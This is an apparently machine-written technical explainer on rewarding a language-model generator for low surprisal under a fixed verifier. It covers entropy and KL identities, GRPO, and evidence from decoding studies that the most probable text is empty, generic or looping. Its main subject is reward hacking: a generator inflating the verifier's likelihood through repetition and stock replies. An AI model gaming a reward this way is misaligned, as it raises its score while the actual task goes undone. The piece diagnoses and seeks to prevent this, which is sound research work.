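# Degenerate text from training a generator to minimise a fixed verifier's surprisal, and how to prevent it

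## How a verifier's surprisal becomes a training reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. One language model, the *verifier*, can help train another, the *generator*. The generator writes responses to prompts, the verifier computes how predictable each response is, and a training algorithm adjusts the generator to produce predictable responses more often. The verifier never changes. This method needs no human ratings or answer key, so it is cheap and works on almost any kind of text. Its weakness is that a text can be predictable because it repeats itself or consists of stock phrases, as well as because it is correct and well written. "Verifier" is the usual term in this research, but it is slightly misleading because the model only supplies probabilities and doesn't check facts or run tests.

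### Surprisal and perplexity

Language models handle text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the text so far is "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next token, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Once "all" is added to the text, the model computes new probabilities and gives "the" 0.77.

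The *surprisal* of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. If $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ of the response and $q$ the verifier's probability, then

$$s_t = -\ln q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Surprisal computed with the natural logarithm is measured in *nats*. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds 0.69 nats. Suppose the model gives "fish" a probability of 0.60 and "paperwork" 0.001 as endings to the textbook's sentence (both figures are invented).

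| Token | Probability | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| the | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| fish | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| *or* paperwork | 0.001 | 6.91 |

"All the fish" has an average surprisal of 0.53 nats per token, and "all the paperwork" has 2.66. *Perplexity* is $e$ raised to the average surprisal, which gives 1.7 for "all the fish" and 14.3 for "all the paperwork". It is roughly the number of equally likely options at each step. One unexpected word in three multiplies the perplexity by about eight here, whether that word is a mistake or a joke.

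Researchers normally use perplexity to compare models. *N-gram Language Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, reports the perplexity of three simple models on 1.5 million words of the Wall Street Journal. The model that ignored context scored 962, the one that used the previous word 170, and the one that used the previous two words 109. All three were tested on the same human-written text, so a lower score means a better model. A surprisal reward instead fixes the model and varies the text, and nothing in the definition makes text with lower perplexity better. Greedy decoding, in which a model always emits its single most probable token, gives a reason to doubt that it is. Jurafsky and Martin call the result "generic and often quite repetitive", and for most tasks people prefer text with some randomness in it.

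### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Surprisal is defined for a single text, but training changes the generator's whole distribution over texts, so we need three more quantities. A toy language from the textbook's chapter on simple models illustrates all three. Its words are "red", "green" and "blue". The verifier is one of the chapter's models, which gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. In this example, the generator, $p$, chooses each word a third of the time.

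*Entropy* is the average surprisal of a distribution under itself, $H(p) = -\sum p \ln p$. It comes to 1.10 nats for the generator and 0.64 for the verifier, whose output is less varied. *Cross-entropy* takes samples from one distribution and measures their surprisal under the other: $H(p,q) = -\sum p \ln q$, or 1.61 nats for the generator's samples under the verifier. Cross-entropy can never fall below the entropy of the distribution that supplied the samples. The gap between them is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

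$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum p \ln \frac{p}{q} = H(p,q) - H(p) = 1.61 - 1.10 = 0.51 \text{ nats}.$$

This is the *reverse* divergence, which averages over the generator's own samples. The *forward* divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \parallel p)$, averages over the verifier's samples and is 0.46 nats. The two can differ far more than they do here. For a generator that emits only "red", the reverse divergence is 0.22 nats, because the verifier often emits "red" too. The forward divergence is infinite, because the verifier sometimes emits "green" and this generator never does. Reverse divergence penalises a generator for emitting text to which the verifier assigns low probability, but hardly penalises it for leaving out text the verifier would emit.

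Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, apply these definitions to the training reward. Their method, Cross-Model Entropy or CME, rewards a generator with the negative of its surprisal under a separate verifier. Averaged over the generator's responses, that reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\,[\ln q(y \mid x)] = -H(p,q) = -H(p) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q).$$

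Raising the reward therefore draws the generator toward the verifier and also favours low entropy, meaning less variety. The identity is exact when the reward is the log-probability of the whole response. Gorbett and Shirazi mostly score token by token, which they describe as a heuristic that pushes in the same direction.

### From scores to updates

Reinforcement learning on text adjusts a generator to increase the average reward of the responses it samples. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced one method for doing this, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), to train a mathematics model. With a surprisal reward, GRPO repeats the following steps.

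1. Sample a group of responses, or *rollouts*, to one prompt from the generator.
2. Run each response through the verifier and take its average surprisal, with the sign reversed, as the reward $r_i$.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward $\mu$ and divide by its standard deviation $\sigma$. The result, $\hat A_i = (r_i - \mu)/\sigma$, is the response's *advantage*.
4. Change the generator's weights so that the tokens in responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those in responses with a negative advantage less so. Then sample afresh.

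If four responses have average surprisals of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.6 nats, their mean reward is −1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.37, so their advantages are +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60. The update makes the two most predictable responses more likely and the last less likely, and does not push the third either way.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm on which GRPO builds, estimates the baseline with a second trained network, usually about as large as the generator. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need this network. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question, and Gorbett and Shirazi sampled eight. Both algorithms also limit the size of each update. They compute the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and once that ratio has moved more than a set margin from 1 in the rewarded direction (20 per cent for Gorbett and Shirazi), moving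 it further doesn't improve the training objective.

Because advantages are normalised within the group, the algorithm responds only to differences between responses to the same prompt, so the best-scoring of four tedious answers still gets a positive advantage. The size of the differences matters little. Surprisals of 0.996, 0.998, 1.000 and 1.006 would give the same advantages as the four above, although the differences are a hundred times smaller. When the responses are identical, the standard deviation is zero and the formula breaks down, so implementations set every advantage to zero and the step is wasted, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. A generator whose samples have all become the same has no better alternatives in the group to learn from.

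Most descriptions of the method include one more term, a *KL penalty*. It measures the generator's divergence from a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the generator from before training, and discourages large departures from it. This is a different divergence from the one in the reward identity: the penalty ties the generator to its own past, while the reward pulls it toward the verifier. The placement varies as well. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains on scores from a model of human preferences, subtracts the penalty from the reward. GRPO usually adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out:

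$$L = L_{\text{policy gradient}} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel p_{\text{ref}}).$$

*DeepSeekMath* adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of the reward, which keeps the advantage calculation simple. The penalty also still acts on a group of identical responses, where equal rewards make every advantage zero and the reward contributes no gradient. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength, and *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04.

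Many recent systems drop the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to solve mathematics problems with software tools, omits it to encourage exploration. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) note in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the developers of Olmo 3, an open family of models, also omitted it. Gorbett and Shirazi include the penalty in their published objective and credit it with limiting drift toward the verifier, but the training details in their appendix list $\beta$ as zero.

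### Why anyone wants this reward

A program can reward a generator for a correct answer to a mathematics problem or for code that passes tests, but no program can check a letter of condolence or an explanation of herd immunity. For such tasks, developers collect human preferences between pairs of responses, which is expensive. Some researchers have tried to avoid outside judgement by rewarding a generator for agreeing with the majority of its own samples, or for its own confidence. Gorbett and Shirazi object that these schemes strengthen whatever errors the generator makes consistently. Majority voting also requires short answers that can be counted, so it cannot be used for essays.

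A separate verifier avoids both difficulties and adds little computation. The generator needs 500 steps to write a 500-token response, because each token depends on those before it. The verifier can score the finished response in one forward pass, since all the tokens are already known and it can compute their probabilities in parallel. It needs no extra training or instructions about what to look for, though it does take up memory alongside the generator. It also scores every token, whereas an answer checker gives one result for the whole response.

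This reward is useful only if low surprisal goes with quality. Gorbett and Shirazi assume that it tends to. In their example, a thoughtful answer averages 0.6 nats under the verifier and a vacuous one averages 3.4, with the surprisal rising where the tautology begins. One pair of answers is weak evidence, and the link must also keep holding during training, when the algorithm searches for whatever lowers surprisal.

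*Reward hacking* occurs when training raises a score without improving what the score stands for. Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that a learned reward is always a proxy for what people want, and that a language model trained against it can exploit its mistakes. With a surprisal reward, this takes the form of *likelihood inflation*, in which the verifier assigns a higher probability to text that is no better. Gorbett and Shirazi argue that a verifier from a different model family is harder to exploit than a generator's own confidence. That is plausible, but the generator can still lower such a verifier's surprisal by producing text that almost any language model would predict, such as a repeated sentence.

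Loss of variety is a separate problem. Korbak and colleagues show that even a perfect reward would not prevent it, because plain reward maximisation puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. For example, a generator that answered every request for a poem about the sea with the same poem would lack variety, even if that poem were the best one.

### Three forms of collapse

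"Collapse" covers several faults that need different measurements. The most visible is *repetition within a response*, where a word, sentence or paragraph recurs until the text stops. A reader can spot it in a single output.

*Generic content across prompts* is detectable only by comparing outputs. A generator might answer both a question about a lease and one about a sore knee by saying that every situation is different and that a professional can help. Each reply is fluent and free of repetition, and might pass for a cautious answer if read alone.

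*Sameness across samples* means that a generator's responses to one prompt are too alike. For example, eight stories written for the same lighthouse prompt might all feature an old keeper, a storm and a letter. Each story may be specific and well written, so scoring them one at a time doesn't reveal the repetition. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that collapse in reinforcement learning generally follows this pattern, in which the reward improves and individual outputs score highly, while the damage appears only in measurements over many outputs.

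The distinction between the last two follows Kirk and Mediratta, whose conference slides separate diversity among several outputs for the same input from diversity across inputs. In their comparison, RLHF reduced both relative to training on example responses. Outputs can also vary more in wording while varying less in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues measured both kinds of variety in 16 responses per prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3. On story prompts, the version trained to reason before answering scored 0.80 for variety of wording, up from 0.23 for the untuned base model, so a count of repeated phrases would have shown an improvement even though variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

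*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses the common term "mode collapse" for lost diversity and notes that it can help or harm depending on the case. For example, if a model is asked sixteen times for the capital of Australia, its answers should be identical. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that outputs can also be more varied than the human or other target text they should resemble, depending on the model and the data.

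A generator's responses may already lack variety before training with the surprisal reward begins. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 lost 62 per cent of the base model's variety in meaning during training on example responses, before any reinforcement learning. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards other than surprisal, kept 93 per cent on average. Similar responses are therefore evidence against the surprisal reward only if the same measure showed more variety before training with it.

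## What minimising surprisal favours

A generator gets the highest possible surprisal reward by always answering a given prompt with the one response to which the verifier gives the highest probability. This can do harm because, as researchers have found since at least 2015, a model's most probable text is often dull, repetitive or empty.

### Why the optimum is one response

Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the generator gives response $y$ to some prompt, and $q(y)$ the verifier's probability for the same response. The average reward, $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[\ln q(y)]$, equals $-H(p) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q)$, so training can raise it by lowering either the generator's entropy or its divergence from the verifier. Once the generator matches the verifier, the divergence is zero and any change increases it, but the reward can still rise if entropy falls by more than the divergence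 grows. Because the reward is an average of $\ln q(y)$ weighted by $p(y)$, it cannot exceed the largest value of $\ln q(y)$. Ties aside, the generator reaches that maximum only by always giving the response to which the verifier assigns the highest probability.

Suppose a prompt has three acceptable responses, and the verifier gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The table compares four generators, with all quantities in nats.

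| Generator's probabilities | Entropy | Reverse KL | Surprisal reward | Distillation objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 (matches the verifier) | 1.08 | 0 | −1.08 | 0 |
| 0.464, 0.355, 0.181 | 1.03 | 0.02 | −1.05 | −0.02 |
| 0.786, 0.207, 0.007 | 0.55 | 0.40 | −0.95 | −0.40 |
| 1, 0, 0 (always gives the first) | 0 | 0.92 | −0.92 | −0.92 |

Moving from the top row to the bottom adds 0.92 nats of divergence but removes 1.08 nats of entropy, so the reward rises by 0.16 nats. In the bottom row, the generator no longer produces the second or third response, even though nothing is wrong with either and the verifier itself would give one or the other 60 per cent of the time.

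*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) shows that, among all distributions with a given entropy, the one closest to $q$ in reverse KL is proportional to $q(y)^{1/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a *temperature* between 0 and 1. Lower temperatures shift more probability to the outputs that are already most probable. When entropy is fixed, the smallest divergence also gives the highest surprisal reward, so no generator with the same entropy can earn more reward than these sharpened copies of the verifier. The middle rows show the copies at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.1. Actual training needn't pass through these distributions, but it has the same end point.

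The second response becomes more common before it disappears. When the generator matches the verifier, the second response's reward of −1.05 is slightly above the generator's average of −1.08, so its probability rises at first. As the third response disappears, the average rises past −1.05, and the second response starts to become rarer too. A small difference in reward is enough for this, particularly under GRPO, which rescales the differences within each group of samples.

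*Distillation*, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher, looks similar but has a different optimum. The on-policy form also samples from the student and scores the samples with the teacher's probabilities, but it subtracts the student's own log-probability:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[\ln q(y) - \ln p(y)] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q).$$

This is at most zero, and it reaches zero only when the student matches the teacher. Subtracting $\ln p(y)$ lowers a response's score as the student gives that response more often. At a perfect match, all three responses in the example score zero, so training no longer changes the student.

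Gorbett and Shirazi call their method a reinforcement-learning form of on-policy distillation because maximising their reward minimises the reverse KL "up to a generator-entropy term". They say it differs from MiniLLM, an earlier distillation method, in GRPO's rescaling of rewards and in the KL penalty. The entropy term seems a more important difference than the rescaling. Minimising the reverse KL alone would train the generator to copy the verifier, but adding the entropy term makes the target one response per prompt, unless something else in the objective (such as that KL penalty) prevents this.

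### Totals, averages and single tokens

The example treats each response as one item, but a verifier scores tokens, and the way a trainer combines those scores changes which response is best. Consider an answer of 20 tokens with an average surprisal of 1.2 nats. A second response gives the same answer and then repeats a phrase for another 380 tokens, at 0.02 nats each. A third is a stock reply of six tokens at 0.6 nats. (All the figures are invented.)

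| Response | Tokens | Total surprisal | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock reply | 6 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Answer | 20 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Answer, then a loop | 400 | 31.6 | 0.079 |

If the reward is based on total surprisal, the stock reply ranks first and the loop last. No token has a probability above 1, so an additional token can never lower the total, which favours short responses whatever they contain.

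Dividing by length removes that advantage but creates a worse one. Any token less surprising than the average so far pulls the average down, so the loop now scores 15 times better than the plain answer. Extending the loop to the 2,048-token limit that Gorbett and Shirazi set would lower the average further, to 0.03 nats. The stock reply also scores better than the real answer on this measure, so averaging doesn't prevent blandness either.

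The entropy identity holds exactly only for total surprisal, but Gorbett and Shirazi's whole-response training reward uses the average. Average surprisal can favour text to which the verifier assigns a very low overall probability. For example, the looping response in the table is about one two-thousandth as probable as the plain answer, because its extra tokens add 7.6 nats of surprisal.

Their main method uses neither. It credits each token only for its own surprisal, compared with the surprisal of tokens at the same position in the other responses to the prompt. The 20 tokens of the real answer therefore receive the same credit whether or not a loop follows them, and the token that begins a repetition gets no credit for the low-surprisal tokens that come after it.

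With token-by-token credit, the loop no longer raises the reward for the answer, but the looping tokens are still rewarded themselves. From position 21 onwards, GRPO compares these tokens, at 0.02 nats, with the tokens at the same positions in the other responses. If some of those responses contain ordinary prose there, the looping tokens get the higher reward, and the update makes them more probable in that context. Ignoring the complications of rescaling, the best generator under this scheme always emits the verifier's most probable next token given the text so far, which is greedy decoding with the verifier's probabilities.

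The reward also probably does nothing directly to make a generator stop once it has answered. To compare models that divide text into tokens differently, Gorbett and Shirazi match tokens by the characters they cover and give no credit to a token without a match. A marker that ends the response covers no characters, so it would presumably receive no credit.

### What a model's most probable text looks like

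Most of the evidence on this comes from studies published between 2015 and 2023. The researchers were trying to get good text from an already trained model by choosing the text with the highest probability, rather than training a generator against a verifier. Their models were far weaker than current ones, but a surprisal reward favours the same high-probability text.

The problem appeared early in dialogue models. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a model on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles and ranked its candidate replies by average log-probability. For "How old are you?", "I don't know" came top at −0.79, while "Twenty-five" scored −1.64. For "what is your name?", the same reply scored −0.91 and "My name is Robert" −1.55. "I don't know" scored higher even though only 0.45 per cent of the sentences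 in the training data contained it, because informative replies divide their probability among many names and ages, while one evasive reply fits almost any question.

To remedy this, Li and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the reply's log-probability without the message from its score, so that a reply scored well only if the message made it more likely. Used directly, this score sometimes selected ungrammatical replies, because the subtracted term penalises fluent text as well as generic text. A related version reranked complete candidates by also scoring how well each reply predicted the message. On Twitter conversations, this version raised the number of distinct word pairs per generated word from 0.107 to 0.270 and improved overlap with human replies.

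*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) is the usual reference for longer text. They had GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) continue the openings of web pages, producing 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each of several methods. These included greedy decoding, beam search and nucleus sampling. *Beam search* keeps several partial texts at once (16 here) and so finds more probable continuations overall. *Nucleus sampling*, which the paper introduced, draws each token at random from the smallest set of tokens that together hold most of the probability. A continuation counted as repetitive if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

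| Text | Perplexity | Average surprisal (nats) | Ends in repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 2.52 | 0.28% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 3.12 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling (95% of probability) | 13.13 | 2.57 | 0.36% |
| Top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 1.25 | 8.86% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.41 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 0.39 | 28.94% |

The two methods that seek probable text produced surprisals about a sixth of the human level, and a large share of their output ended in loops. When continuing a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university until the passage ended. Sampling from all tokens produced text that was more surprising than human writing and often incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that good text should have about the same perplexity as human text. A reward that always favours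 lower surprisal would keep pushing the generator below the human level.

Beam search repeated less than greedy decoding, although its text was slightly more probable. Holtzman and colleagues attribute most of the reduction in repetition to shorter outputs, so it is weak evidence that searching harder solves the problem. When beam search kept 64 or more partial texts, both GPT-2 Large and the larger GPT-2 model ended their output immediately after the unicorn prompt.

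Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used an exact search to find a machine translation model's most probable output. A partial translation's total log-probability can only fall as it grows, so the search can abandon any branch that scores below the best complete translation found so far. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8 per cent of 2,169 English sentences translated into German, and for nearly all sentences of more than 40 tokens. The score for overlap with human translations fell from 30.3 with beam search to 2.1 with exact search. Ordinary translation systems worked only because their search was too weak to find the most probable translation.

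Stahlberg and Byrne also tried averaging over length, on the half of the test set where exact search was feasible. Outputs returned to a normal length and scored 36.4, against 37.0 for ordinary beam search. But this doesn't show that averaging avoids long loops like the one in the invented example, because the search covered only translations up to roughly 1.2 times the length of the source sentence.

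Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that even a perfect language model need not rank good text first, so a better verifier may not either. Suppose that a scientific paper could have $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, and that a tiny fraction of the training data consists of ten bad outputs, such as an empty text. With so many good abstracts, each has a minute probability. Unless the bad fraction is below about $8 \times 10^{-30}$, one of the ten bad outputs is the most probable text, and a perfect model would reproduce that ranking. Sampling from this model would almost never reveal the problem. For a simple sentence with only 20 good translations, up to a third of the data could be bad before a bad output ranked first.

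The argument predicts trouble on open-ended prompts, and Yoshida and colleagues found roughly that when they ran exact searches on models with seven billion parameters. The base model LLaMA's most probable response was empty for 70.7 per cent of 1,000 instructions. That fell to 16 per cent for Alpaca and 7.7 per cent for Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. But Guanaco's top response was often a piece of the prompt, and Alpaca's was a marker for no output on 46 prompts. The prompts with good top responses were mostly factual questions with one answer.

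Their most encouraging result was that, when they fixed the length in advance, the most probable outputs of a translation model and a small story model were nearly always fluent, though they could only search up to 12 tokens. Fixing the length rules out the empty response but not other degenerate outputs, such as a copy of the prompt, which can be as long as a good answer.

A biased coin helps explain why the most probable text is so unlike ordinary samples. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet almost every real sequence has about 40 tails. Similarly, according to work cited in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of methods for producing text from language models, a model's most probable outputs often lie outside the set of texts it typically produces. For human text, Holtzman and colleagues conjecture a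 further reason, which is that people avoid stating the obvious and so keep returning to less predictable words.

Probability is still a useful guide to quality, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 GPT-2 continuations that covered a wide range of log-probabilities. Ratings improved as total log-probability rose to about −58, then worsened as it rose further, a pattern they named the *likelihood trap*. For an opening about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, a reasonable continuation had a log-probability of −74, while one that copied the opening sentences had −14. For an opening about a telephone menu, the figures were −229 for nonsense, −86 for a sensible continuation and −23 for a repetitive one.

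Zhang and colleagues' samples were all 30 tokens long, so the turning point is about 1.9 nats per token, and the trap isn't just a preference for short text. The sample was only 100 sentences from one old model, so the exact location of the turning point deserves little weight. The shape of the curve matters more, because it implies that a surprisal reward could improve a poor generator for a while and then damage it while the reward kept rising, so the reward alone wouldn't show when the damage began.

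Fewer than 0.5 per cent of GPT-2's samples for one prompt fell beyond the turning point. Someone sampling from a fixed model could ignore them, but they matter in training because each update makes the best-scoring samples more common in the next round. However, training can only reinforce text that the generator produces, so a generator that never loops is never rewarded for looping. At GPT-2's looping rate of 0.22 per cent, a run that sampled eight responses to each of 5,000 prompts would contain about 90 loops. Stronger models would presumably produce fewer.

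### Repetition that reinforces itself

This reward favours loops because the surprisal of repeated text falls as the repetition continues. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a phrase rose with every repetition, for nearly all the phrases they tried. In 2022, Xu, Liu and colleagues measured the effect systematically in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They fed sentences copied 100 times to a model about the size of GPT-2 Large, trained on Wikipedia articles. They checked whether, for example, the model gave "oranges" a higher probability after "I love oranges. I love" than it did the first time.

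Repeating a sentence usually made its tokens more probable. After a single copy, the probability of more than 90 per cent of tokens had risen. Probabilities then climbed almost steadily with each further copy before levelling off. The effect appeared for sentences from books and Wikipedia, and even for strings of random words. It was stronger for sentences that were more probable to begin with, which a reward for low surprisal already favours. Human writers almost never repeat a sentence immediately, and in the Wikipedia text only about 0.02 per cent of sentences repeated the one before.

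With a verifier that behaves this way, a sentence has its full surprisal the first time it appears and progressively less with each copy. The 0.02 nats per token in the earlier example corresponds to a probability of 98 per cent, which is higher than the average ceiling in this experiment. The example therefore exaggerates how far surprisal falls with repetition for a model of that kind, but it does fall.

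Why do models learn this? Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blame the standard training objective, which raises the probability of the correct next token and pays little attention to which wrong token comes first. They added a term that lowers the probability of unwanted tokens:

$$L_{\text{unlikelihood}} = -\sum_{c \in C} \ln\bigl(1 - p(c \mid y_{<t})\bigr).$$

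In the simpler version, the set $C$ contains the tokens that have already appeared in the text, except the correct next token. In a second version, the model writes its own continuations, and the penalty applies to any token in a repeated phrase.

Their test model continued Wikipedia passages for 100 tokens. They counted what share of four-word sequences in each continuation were duplicates.

| Model and decoding | Duplicate four-word sequences | Perplexity on human text |
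|---|---|---|
| Standard training, greedy | 44.2% | 25.64 |
| Standard training, beam search | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Both unlikelihood terms, greedy | 5.8% | 26.72 |
| Both unlikelihood terms, beam search | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | – |

Crowdworkers preferred the retrained model to the original in 82 per cent of comparisons. The final column shows that two models with almost the same perplexity on human text can assign very different probabilities to loops, because human text contains hardly any. Low perplexity on ordinary test data therefore doesn't ensure that a model would be a safe verifier.

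Xu and colleagues proposed a related method. They trained their model on artificially repeated sentences, with a loss that was lowest when each copy was half as probable as the one before. This reduced repetition without raising perplexity. Both groups applied their methods to the generator. Applying them to a verifier should make it assign loops high surprisal instead of low, although neither paper tested this.

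Eliminating loops would still leave other kinds of collapse. The 2021 thesis *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* found that GPT-2 trained with the unlikelihood term repeated itself less but still wrote rather similar texts whatever the context. The count of repeated phrases did not detect this generic content.

Reinforcement learning can also reduce repetition when the reward penalises it. In *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021) rewarded GPT-2 for a low share of duplicate four-word sequences and alternated this with unlikelihood and ordinary training. In the small model, the share of duplicates under greedy decoding fell from 5.6 per cent with unlikelihood training alone to between 0.5 and 0.9 per cent, with similar perplexity. They also tried giving each token its own reward, based on whether its phrase was new or would recur, but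 one reward for the whole text worked better. Their reward was very different from surprisal, so this doesn't settle whether per-token or whole-text rewards are safer when the reward comes from a verifier.

### Whether current models still loop

Larger models and better instruction data made severe repetition less common in the early 2020s, but it returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest. They sampled 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures, and counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times.

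Every model looped at low temperature. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen looped in 76 per cent of responses and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37 per cent. Models looped more often on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 per cent of responses to the hardest third of problems and 13 per cent of responses to the easiest third. Across all problems it looped in 30 per cent of responses, compared with 4 per cent for the larger model whose reasoning it had learned to imitate. Several ordinary instruction-tuned models, which don't write long chains of reasoning, looped very little.

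Developers deal with this by adding randomness to sampling. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that they usually recommend temperatures of 0.6 to 1 for reasoning models. This protects users, but it wouldn't protect a training run with a surprisal reward. Gorbett and Shirazi already sample at a temperature of 1 during training. The randomness affects which responses are scored, but the verifier's probabilities still determine which of them earn the most reward.

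Pipis and colleagues' main explanation is that models repeat when the next useful step is hard to identify. Suppose the correct next step in a proof should have a probability of 0.7, and restating a known fact should have 0.3. A model that can't distinguish the correct step from four others splits the 0.7 equally among all five, giving each 0.14. Restating the fact is then the most probable choice, and after restating it, the model faces the same choice again. A small model that they trained on an artificial path-finding task did this. With greedy decoding, it kept returning to the start and reached the goal only 5.5 per cent of the time, whereas choosing a path at random would have succeeded 20 per cent of the time.

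The same reasoning applies when the verifier is uncertain how to solve a problem. With these numbers, the correct step would have a surprisal of 0.36 nats under a fully competent verifier, but it has 1.97 nats under the uncertain one, compared with 1.20 for stalling. The reward would therefore favour stalling over making progress on the problems where the verifier can provide the least guidance.

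Their second explanation applies even without a hard step. Small errors in a model's probabilities persist, so if it slightly overrates one of several equally good options, it tends to overrate the same option at the next similar decision. Greedy decoding always picks the option rated highest, so even a slight error can lead to the same choice every time. In a version of the path-finding task with no hard step, the model revisited one path almost 12 times on average under greedy decoding, and about twice with some randomness.

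The self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured in 2022 also persists in reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues found that the model's probabilities look fairly normal at the start of a loop and become more concentrated as it continues. Very little training data may be enough to cause this. In the artificial task, when one training example in a thousand was an endless loop, the model's probability of repeating the loop rose towards 1 as the loop went on. Without those examples, it stayed about constant.

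It is unclear how far these results apply to a verifier, because Pipis and colleagues measured how often models fall into loops in their own writing. A verifier scores another model's text, which may contain loops that the verifier would never have started. An instruction-tuned model that rarely loops in its own writing could still give the tenth copy of a sentence a very low surprisal.

### Where repetition comes from inside the network

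Repeated text has low surprisal partly because language models have a circuit for copying. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which contain *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, describes how two kinds of head work together to copy. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B. The first kind adds to each token some information about the token before it, so C is marked as following B. At the second B, an *induction head* finds the token marked this way and raises the probability of C. This circuit lets a model continue a list or reuse a name from earlier in a document, but it also makes the continuation of any repeated sentence more probable.

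Repetition can arise in more than one way. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, cut 16,000 human-written sentences to their first 50 characters and had Pythia, a family of open research models from 2023, continue them greedily. The output fell into a cycle 82 per cent of the time. They then compared these spontaneous loops with loops they had induced by putting the same phrase in the prompt twice, and found that the model produced identical repeated words in different ways.

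The model's confidence started low in provoked loops and rose sharply after the second cycle, whereas in spontaneous loops it was high from the start. Two attention heads contributed in both cases, but in spontaneous loops they became strongly active only once the text contained two copies, as expected of a copying circuit. Before that, many heads each contributed a little, and none clearly pushed towards a different continuation. Something other than copying apparently starts a spontaneous loop, and copying then helps to sustain it.

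*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly divides repetition into two kinds. One depends on induction heads, which can come to dominate the output, and on individual neurons that amplify the copying signal. The other appears very early in training and occurs even without repeated text in the prompt. In this second kind, attention concentrates on tokens with little content, such as line breaks, and the model defaults to repetition.

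Researchers disagree about whether repetition comes from the training data or the network. In the strongest experiment supporting the data explanation, from 2023, GPT-2 models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text. Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared 17 existing models in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*. Starting from each of 96 random pairs of tokens, the test repeatedly took the model's most probable next token, given only the last two tokens. In eight models, a large share of the starts ended with one token repeating for ever.

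The most useful comparison was between Pythia and GPT-Neo, two model families trained on the same text. In six of the seven models tested, the most common destination was a line break. Across a wide range of sizes, all the Pythia models then tended to stay there, while none of the GPT-Neo models did. Training data alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model gets stuck, at least on this test. However, the test is far from normal use. With 16 tokens of context instead of two, the sticking points disappeared in four of six models, and Vera Zúñiga didn't establish how the measure relates to loops in ordinary generated text.

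Before training begins, it is safer to measure directly how much surprisal a candidate verifier assigns to looping text. This can be done by feeding it repeated sentences, as Xu and colleagues did, and takes only a few forward passes.

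## Cross-Model Entropy as the only reward

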